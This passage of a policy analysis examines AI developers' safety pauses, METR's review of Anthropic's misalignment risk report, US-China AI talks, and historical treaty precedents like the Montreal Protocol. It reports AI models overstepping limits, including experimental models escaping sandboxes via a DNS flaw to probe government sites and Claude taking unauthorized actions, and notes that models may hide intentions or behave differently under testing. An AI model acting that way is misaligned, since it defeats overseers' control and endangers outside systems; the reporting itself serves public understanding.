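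This is probably the best example so far of a developer doing what its framework required when a model neared a threshold. But OpenAI itself decided how dangerous Astra was, wrote the new safety standard and judged when its work met it. The monitoring is also weakened by relying partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's goals accurately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

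The new controls soon failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI halted training again in September. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

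If those dates are right, the halt had already begun when Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. OpenAI did not announce the resumption of training until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI set out its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which begins with keeping models in sealed environments during research.

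Anthropic was also slow to disclose its summer training pause. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic had stopped only the riskier parts of its training. But for at least part of August, outsiders had reason to think that only OpenAI had slowed down.

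Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. They could not return until their teams met specified security goals.

Unlike the other three, Anthropic's November delay was not forced by an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January.

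Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model. At that speed, even a company that stopped completely for six weeks would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92.

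Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, so the delay does not seem to have worried investors. Other news may have moved the share price, but the rise makes it harder to argue that market pressure forces companies to keep going.

At the same time, Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company calls this rule experimental and can drop it. But because the rule sets a specific waiting period, an evaluator working inside the company could check whether Anthropic follows it.

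The companies' own statements are the main evidence for all four halts. Outsiders can't see what is running in a data centre, and they would need Anthropic's earlier schedule to confirm that training was due to begin in November. The statements about the summer and September halts are easier to believe, because the companies had to admit to embarrassing failures to explain them.

### What METR could check

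Anthropic's risk reports are part of what replaced its old promise to pause. In the August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed that it had a model more powerful than Mythos that it did not plan to release, though it was not broadly slowing development.

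METR assessed the claim about misalignment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

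METR had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

Even with this access, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. An outsider can check whether a company ran the tests it described, how well its monitoring works, and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Establishing that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave is much harder, because a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the risk was low mostly because the models were weak, the finding will also go out of date as they improve.

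METR has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic because it depends on the company's cooperation for this kind of access, but the review does not read as if METR held back.

### What happened to governments' promises

Many diplomatic texts are too vague to score. The Bletchley Declaration, for instance, committed its signatories mostly to further discussion. Promises to pass a law, keep a rule or create an institution are easier to check.

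The clearest reversal was in the United States. In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' voluntary commitments at the same time, so the commitments the government had asked for outlasted its binding rule.

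Trump kept a campaign promise when he revoked Biden's order. Such reversals are normal after an election, but they still cause problems for foreign governments that had planned around the old policy. The US government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of administration. The new administration renamed the institute responsible for them and later signed agreements with more companies.

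Britain's Labour government still has not introduced a bill to create the binding rules the party promised before the 2024 election. This is harder to excuse than the American reversal, because the party that made the promise is still in power. However, Britain has kept its testing institute through changes of governing party and name.

The EU has delayed part of its AI law. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as choosing job applicants and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

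The EU had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies would need to follow were not ready. Businesses that had prepared on time still lost some of the benefit of doing so. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers, began on schedule. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

China has begun to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in 2025, so it has kept that promise so far. But the organisation also helps China gain influence, so this is weak evidence that the government would keep a promise that restricted Chinese companies.

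China's record on legislation looks more like Britain's. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The government has since resumed work on a law but has not yet passed one.

Promises about safety itself are much harder to check in China. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders measure whether it keeps AI under human control, and nine leading Chinese developers have released test results for only a small fraction of their models. DeepSeek's new policy will be easier to check because the company promised a model card with every general-purpose model, and anyone can see whether the next one has it.

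### Which promises have lasted longest

The companies' promises to test their models and report on them have lasted longest. The White House commitments of July 2023 still stand after more than three years, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. The leading developers continue to publish test results, though sometimes late. Testing and reporting are a small burden compared with pausing, and companies have their own reasons to do them, since customers also want to know what a model can do.

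Developers now seem more willing to pause for a few weeks than to promise in advance that they will. A pause may be enough to deal with a security failure they have already noticed, but it gives a foreign government much less to plan around than a promise would, because nobody outside the company knows what would cause the next pause or how long it would last.

Among government commitments, testing institutes and enacted laws have lasted longest. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023, and each has survived a change of governing party. An institute has staff and working relationships with developers, which a new government may want to keep even if it rejects the old one's diplomacy. Laws are harder to undo than executive orders. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, whereas the EU could delay its law only by passing another one, in public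 and with the agreement of its member states.

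## How does a gap between a company and its government affect negotiations?

When a developer promises more than its government will, an international agreement can become easier or harder to reach. The promise may persuade the developer's own government that strict rules would not be too burdensome. It may also lead the other side to offer less or become suspicious. In September 2026 Chinese officials were openly suspicious of Amodei's plan for a slowdown, yet within two weeks Xi and Trump agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents. There is no good evidence that the companies' statements helped or hindered that agreement. The agreement also required so little of either country that it hardly tests whether such promises affect negotiations.

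### Two negotiations at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators need terms that the other government will sign, but they must also satisfy people at home, such as legislators, ministries, voters and businesses. Putnam defined a country's win-set as all the terms that would win enough support at home. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

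A large win-set makes agreement more likely but weakens the negotiator's bargaining position. If foreign officials know that a president could get almost anything approved, they have reason to ask for more. A president with a stubborn legislature can truthfully say that he would like to concede a point but could not get it ratified.

The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November also had this second, domestic level. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He added that a farm deal could help Trump at home after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. An AI agreement doesn't give any group of voters a benefit as immediate as an export order.

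Developers have no formal vote on an agreement, but they can lobby the people who do. A government also depends on them to carry out any testing or reporting commitments it signs, because they have the models and the records.

Putnam thought that divisions at home could sometimes help countries reach agreement. His main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the United States promised to let oil prices rise and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy, and foreign pressure helped them win the argument. A developer that wants strict rules might be a similar ally for a foreign government. However, the allies Putnam described were mostly inside their governments, while Amodei was fighting his government in court.

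### What makes a signal believable

Negotiators have reasons to exaggerate what they would accept or refuse, so the other side looks for evidence beyond their words. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it falsely is no harder or riskier for the speaker than making it truthfully. Listeners discount cheap talk because someone who did not mean it could say the same thing.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands by making a commitment that will hurt him later if he breaks it, as when a president publicly vows to defend an ally and voters may punish him for backing down. He can also sink costs, which means incurring them immediately, whatever he does afterwards, as when he mobilises an army.

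Developers can send both kinds of signal. Anthropic tied its hands a little by accepting embedded evaluators, who could report a broken commitment. It sank costs when it gave up Pentagon business to keep its limits on military use, and again when it postponed training its next model by six weeks. But a sunk cost is evidence only of how much the company cared at the time. A foreign official can infer little from the six-week delay about what Anthropic would do in a year if a rival were about to overtake it.

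Even a very expensive signal from a company is mainly evidence about that company. Anthropic's loss of the Pentagon's business gave Beijing good reason to believe that the company took its limits seriously. But the Pentagon's response was evidence that Washington, which would sign any agreement, did not want to be bound by those limits.

A statement can be credible even without proof or a binding commitment. If two governments both fear losing control of an AI model, neither gains much by lying to the other about such an incident, so each can take the other's warning fairly seriously. A call for everyone to slow down is harder to believe when it comes from a company that is ahead, because a slowdown could protect its lead.

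### A worked example

Suppose that two states are negotiating safety rules that would apply to both, and that strictness is measured on an invented scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt to development). State A accepts at most 4 and State B requires at least 5, so no deal is possible. State A won't go higher because its officials think stricter rules would ruin its developers, and State B won't go lower because it thinks weaker rules would not justify the inspections it would have to allow.

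A's leading developer then commits itself to 6. This could have three results:

1. A learns that strict rules are affordable. The developer keeps to 6 and still makes money, so A's officials decide that they had overestimated the cost. Their limit rises to 5.5. B still requires 5, and any rule between 5 and 5.5 would now suit both.
2. B enjoys the restraint for nothing. B had been considering a trade concession large enough to raise A's limit by a full point, to 5, which would have made a deal possible. Now that A's main developer is restraining itself anyway, B offers half as much. A's limit rises only to 4.5, and there is still no deal.
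3. B suspects a trick. Its officials ask why a company would volunteer for 6, and decide that moderate rules must favour whoever is already ahead. They now require 6. A still accepts at most 4, so the distance between the two states has grown from 1 to 2.

The first and third results could happen together. A would then accept 5.5 and B would require 6, so the states would still have no deal, even though A had become much more flexible.

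The first result also has a disadvantage for A. Its negotiators can no longer claim that their industry could not survive a rule of 5, because B can point to a company that is surviving at 6. B will probably push for 5.5.

B would be taking a risk in the second case, because the developer can drop its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and other developers in A never made one. A binding rule of 5 for the whole industry may be worth more to B than one company's voluntary 6, so a careful government would still concede something to get it. B also has to believe the restraint is real before relying on it. A government that thinks the developer is bluffing is more likely to react as in the third case.

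### How Beijing reacted to Amodei's essay

China's public reaction was closest to the third case. Two days after Amodei published his essay, the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry was treating one executive's essay as if it were official American policy.

The ministry had some excuse, since the essay called for the US government to stop selling advanced chips to China. But the US government had recently been loosening its chip controls, and it rejected the essay's main proposal, the slowdown.

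Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, offered a better reason for treating an AI company as part of the state. He argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, its maker becomes "strategic infrastructure". Amodei describes AI in roughly those terms, and Hegseth had threatened in February to use emergency powers over industry to make Anthropic supply the military. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that such a company would stay independent in a crisis.

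Other analysts denied that there was any real gap. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several who thought the executives calling for a slowdown and the officials opposing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow while it kept going.

Amodei and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about what to do. When Qi's article appeared, Anthropic and the Pentagon were awaiting an appeals ruling on whether the government could treat the company as a security risk. A Chinese negotiator who assumed that the company and the government were working together would misjudge what either could deliver.

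The most detailed version of the cheap-talk objection came two days later, in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The newspaper listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power:

- $35 billion from Lambda;
- $45 billion from Nscale;
- about $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX;
- more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years.

The argument is that a company would not buy so much if it expected to slow down. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that large companies could afford the tests and audits they were proposing, but smaller competitors would struggle.

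The purchases are a reasonable test of sincerity because they cost far more than an essay, but they are not conclusive. Amodei never proposed to stop training, and Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers and study safety. The newspaper repeated a claim that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, although the company had already disclosed its summer pause. The November delay was a further sacrifice, but a small one compared with a ten-year contract.

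*Global Times* is a party newspaper, but the people it quotes are not officials. Their suspicion may have been sincere, or it may have been useful to a government about to negotiate. The foreign ministry's warning about fearmongering was milder and came with a call for all parties to develop AI together.

In the worked example, B's suspicion makes it demand stricter terms. China did not publicly do the same. On 28 September, two weeks after the ministries criticised the essay, China called its new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing could distrust Anthropic and still make a deal with Trump, because the deal did not depend on Anthropic's promises.

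### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Before the September summit, Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May and signed nothing. In a more positive analysis, Fudan University (2026) credited the May meeting with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two countries.

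Formal talks began in September, during a round of trade consultations in the United States. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same ministry had denounced Amodei's essay ten days earlier. Putting AI into the trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on trade. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

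In public, the two presidents sounded far apart. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The governments then announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two points as the White House, but the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and put the exchange "in" November. The White House also said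 both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's new term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text.

The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also reported plans for a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the working-level contacts were meant to make relations depend less on the two leaders.

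### "Minimum guardrails" and the November dialogue

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would bring the talks closer to what Altman and Amodei had requested. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list model testing.

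Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and they also had trade, farm purchases and Iran to discuss. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves caution because it comes from a financial news site and no joint text like the September announcements supports it. The most specific American account is Bessent's statement that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" but does not list them.

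| Subject | What the governments have announced or described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, with another round due in November | Whether that round took place |
| Incident channel | A direct way for each government to warn the other | Who staffs it, which incidents count and what happens after a warning |
| "Minimum guardrails" | According to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | Any other guardrails, and how either side would check them |

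There is no public evidence that the November round took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Kanchwala noted that Bessent does not seem to have held follow-up talks with his Chinese counterpart in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately. The governments could say that the presidents' own conversation counted, but an hour on many subjects is a poor substitute for officials comparing ways to test models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

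The incident channel could be useful even without a broader agreement, but only if the two governments agree on which incidents it covers. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and began probing Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of mistake in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. A prompt call from Washington might prevent it, if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

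The US government would learn of an AI incident in time to use its channel with China only if the company involved reported it quickly, so the channel depends on companies more than the announcements suggest. Altman's call at the Security Council for fast incident reporting therefore complements his government's agreement with China. If a developer waited weeks to admit an escape, the channel would be nearly useless for that incident.

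### Did the companies influence the talks?

The two governments' plan for a dialogue predates Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for international coordination. Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters reported the plan on 21 July, more than seven weeks earlier. The governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel two weeks after the essay, but this timing doesn't show that the essay led to the agreement.

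The idea of a channel also predates the executives' UN speeches. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system a few days later, on 23 September. The two proposals were similar, as Roytburg says, but Amodei's speech cannot have inspired the American one.

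The essay or earlier private conversations might still have influenced Bessent. Officials read the news, and Altman was expected at the state dinner for Xi. But no official has publicly credited a company with the idea, and the published texts do not mention any company. Notes of the meetings or testimony from the officials who prepared them could settle the question.

It seems at least as likely that the companies and governments were responding to the same events. Models had broken into outside systems over the summer, which gave executives a reason to ask for incident reports and officials a reason to want a hotline. Bessent was also worried about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times explained the talks differently, saying Washington feared it was losing the AI race after China had formed partnerships with 28 countries in July.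 That explanation fits how Beijing portrays itself, and no American official has confirmed it.

The US government's later behaviour gives little support to the first result in the worked example, in which a government learns from its developer and accepts stricter rules. An incident channel might score 1 on a scale of strictness, because it does not require anyone to test a model or slow down. Trump could accept one without changing his mind, and in November he still opposed robust regulation.

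Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to Qi, he said three days after the essay that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. A company's promise can therefore lower its government's limit if politicians take it as proof that rules are unnecessary. In the example, A's limit might fall from 4 to 3.

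There is no clear sign of the second result either. China had never offered to slow down, so it had no offer to withdraw after the American companies paused some of their training. The pauses lasted weeks, and Chinese analysts did not expect them to last longer.

The clearest match between Amodei's requests and later government action is on chips. In September, he asked for a crackdown on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those rented abroad. But the administration was also dealing with a scandal at Nvidia involving spying allegations, which may better explain the timing. It had not adopted Amodei's whole policy, since it still allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence.

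The new restrictions will make it easier for Chinese analysts to claim that company and government want the same thing. The restrictions did not stop the two presidents from discussing AI three days later. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, which suggests that Washington wants to keep chips and safety separate, though Beijing has more reason to link them.

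### When the company promises less than its government

The opposite gap can also prevent an agreement. Suppose State A now offers a rule with a strictness of 6, while its main developer behaves as if the rule were 3. State B still requires at least 5. The offer meets that requirement, but B thinks there is only an even chance that A can make the developer comply. B therefore expects an average strictness of 4.5, halfway between 6 and 3, and refuses.

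A could make the offer credible by passing a law and letting B see that inspectors enforce it. If B then thought compliance was 80 percent likely, its expected payoff would be 5.4 and it would accept. These numbers are also invented, and a cautious government might care more about the worst outcome than the average.

China calls for human control of AI, but its leading developers publish few safety results, so foreign negotiators cannot easily tell whether those companies do what their government promotes. Beijing could probably make them comply if it wanted to. Britain has more trouble securing compliance, because Burnham asks other countries to accept independent checks that his government has no legal power to impose on Google DeepMind.

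A company can also oppose an agreement after its government has signed. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, when it cannot get the deal approved or carried out at home. American treaties are especially vulnerable to involuntary defection because opponents need to persuade only 34 of the 100 senators to block one. A president could avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

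American companies would not all lobby on the same side. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly disagreed with the call for a slowdown in September, Roytburg reports. Global Times says that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many of the companies use because the models are cheap.

Hugging Face's experience helps explain why some companies might resist safety rules that restrict open-weight models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his staff's efforts to use them against the attack by OpenAI's models that summer. His team used an open model from China instead. He thought control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI.

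A treaty restricting open-weight models would probably face opposition from American businesses as well as from Beijing, while a treaty on reporting incidents might face little from either. Governments can consult domestic developers before signing, which makes later opposition less likely but gives the companies an earlier chance to weaken the terms.

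## What happened when industry and government differed in earlier treaties?

Companies helped governments reach strict agreements on ozone and chemical weapons once they knew they could do business under the rules. The drug industry resisted inspections for biological weapons, and the US government rejected them. On climate and cybersecurity, American companies backed international commitments that their president had refused. The United States rejoined the climate commitment and joined the cybersecurity one only after voters had replaced him.

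### Ozone: did DuPont lead or follow?

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The company would decide when the research was good enough, much as AI developers now decide when a model is too dangerous.

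DuPont then spent about a decade opposing most new rules. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that the United States banned most CFC aerosols in the 1970s while European governments did much less, and that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result. In 1980 DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. DuPont also stopped paying for research into substitutes, because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal.

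British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By the following summer, DuPont's scientists had concluded that growing production would do significant damage, and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were calling for an 85 percent cut. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a UN protocol to limit worldwide emissions. It said it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if it had the incentive. But it still saw no immediate hazard in existing emissions and did not offer to stop production.

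The US government wanted much more than that. State Department papers circulated with Benedick (1987), *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, show that in November 1986 American negotiators received authority to seek a freeze, followed by cuts that would eventually end nearly all emissions. The EPA was also under a court order to decide by November 1987 whether to tighten the rules at home. If the talks failed, American producers might face strict limits that their European competitors did not. Secretary of State George Shultz made this argument in June 1987, when other agencies tried to weaken the American position.

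In the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999. Historians disagree about how hard DuPont pushed for these cuts. Smith (1998) writes that from 1986 the company lobbied for deeper cuts than governments had planned, whereas Maxwell and Briscoe say that in 1987 it still publicly opposed an immediate reduction. DuPont's 1986 statement fits the second account better. The company was following its government at this stage, and preferred a modest treaty to a tough American law.

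In 1988 DuPont committed to ending production of the most damaging CFCs before the US government committed to a phase-out. On 15 March a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals, although its chairman had ruled this out earlier that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the announcement did more than the science to put a complete phase-out on the agenda, since the panel had not recommended any policy and DuPont could have defended the Montreal Protocol as it stood. President George H. W. Bush committed the United States to a phase-out by 2000 a year after DuPont's announcement, and the treaty's members agreed to the same date in London in 1990.

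DuPont went further than the treaty, but only about as far as the US government's own negotiating goal in 1986. The company led governments back to that goal after they had compromised on it.

DuPont's motive was at least partly commercial. By the 1980s CFCs earned little, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives more credit to a network of scientists and officials who influenced both DuPont and the US government. The two explanations are compatible, since the science convinced DuPont's managers that rules were coming and the substitutes gave them a reason to welcome those rules.

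The later history of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone, suggests that the substitutes mattered a great deal. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) compares it with CFCs under the same treaty. In 1991 the United States used almost 40 percent of the world's methyl bromide, about half of it on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Growers and producers saw no profit in the alternatives and fought the ban. The US government obtained exemptions that lasted well beyond the 2005 deadline, and in 2003 it threatened to leave the treaty.

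DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but carmakers warned that 140 million American cars still needed them for air conditioning. Falkner reports that the US government, which had been urging everyone to phase out CFCs faster, asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

### ICI and the British position

ICI was both Britain's largest CFC producer and its largest industrial company, and Gareau suggests that this helps explain why Britain resisted controls for so long. The European Community (1985) proposed limiting each country's capacity to make CFCs. European producers had spare capacity, so they could have kept increasing output for years under such a limit.

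In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1988), an opposition MP accused the British government of persuading its European partners to water down their position. Colin Moynihan, a junior environment minister, denied this and said Britain had wanted greater cuts than the Americans. But he confirmed that Britain had argued for a 90 percent ratification requirement before the protocol took effect, which the MP said would have given the Soviet Union a veto.

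The same MP, Allan Roberts, complained that ICI was "fighting desperately to catch up with Du Pont". As ICI caught up, it began telling the British government that an early switch to one family of substitutes was practical. By June 1990 the European Community was proposing to end CFC use by 1997 if possible. A minister described this position as based on Britain's (Hansard, 1990).

ICI's interests and British policy therefore changed at about the same time, as one would expect if the company had a lot of influence. But by 1988 British scientists had also become almost certain that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and Germany was pressing its neighbours to act after its main producer, Hoechst, accepted a phase-out. ICI probably had more effect on how long Britain resisted than on the policy it finally adopted.

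### Why drug companies accepted one set of inspectors and not another

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors into civilian factories to check that nobody is making them. American chemical companies supported the treaty despite the inspections. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, had backed it for over a decade.

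President Bill Clinton also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the disagreement was between industry and sceptical senators. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports that the association's president said in March 1997 that senators were surprised every time he tried to sell them the treaty. The industry had been closely involved in the negotiations to protect its interests. It also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

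The Senate approved the convention the following month. Industry's support weakened the argument that inspections would ruin American business, but Clinton still had to make concessions to Republican senators. Congress was then slow to pass the law implementing the treaty at home, even though the companies that had to comply were in favour. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized the delay.

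The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require countries to declare relevant facilities and allow visits to them. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn their trade secrets. A paper posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) describes a possible compromise in which the host country would negotiate what visitors could see. The host could protect confidential material but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions in another way.

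On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. He said that it would not make violations easier to detect and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer.

The drug industry clearly got a result it wanted, and its main complaint appears in the official explanation. The drug and biotechnology associations had both supported the chemical treaty, so the industry was not hostile to arms control in general. But biological inspections threatened it more. Inspectors can learn a lot at a chemical plant by checking quantities and equipment, but at a drug company they might see a microbe or a process that is the company's most valuable asset.

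Other evidence suggests that Washington would have refused even if the industry had not opposed the protocol. The Arms Control Association, which supported the protocol, argued before the rejection that the draft already met every demand Washington had called critical. If so, the remaining objections probably had more to do with secret defence research and doubts about the whole idea of the protocol. Those doubts were reasonable, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, thinks the talks would have failed anyway because some other governments wanted to weaken the convention. The industry's opposition probably made it easier for Washington to refuse without being the main cause.

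Some negotiators suggested adopting the protocol without the United States. According to NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, the chairman saw no sense in this because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

### "We Are Still In"

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Barack Obama had set the American target at 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. Four days after Trump's announcement, a coalition called We Are Still In declared that it would keep working towards that target. Its 1,219 initial signatories were governors, mayors, companies, investors and universities (We Are Still In, 2017). More than 3,800 leaders eventually signed.

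Other governments listened to the coalition but could not treat it as a substitute for the US government, because only states and regional bodies such as the European Union can join the agreement. CleanTechnica's *Sans Trump, America Reaffirms Commitment To Paris Agreement At COP23* (2017) describes the coalition's plans for its own delegation and pavilion at the UN climate conference in Bonn that November. The coalition also made a submission to the UN's climate dialogue in 2018. No other country followed the United States out of the agreement during Trump's first term. The coalition may have reassured some of them, but they had their own reasons to stay.

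The pledge's effect on emissions is much harder to determine. A 2017 Bloomberg Philanthropies report counted 20 states, 110 cities and more than 1,400 businesses with numerical targets. Those figures count promises, many of which may have predated the declaration. Members conceded at the Bonn conference that they could not meet all the American commitments alone, according to PBS's *U.S. cities, states pledge support for climate accord*.

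By 2024 American emissions were about 20 percent below the 2005 level, well short of the country's target with a year to go. Cheap gas had replaced a lot of coal, wind and solar power had become cheaper, and from 2022 the federal government paid large subsidies for clean energy. Nobody appears to have worked out how much of the fall the coalition caused.

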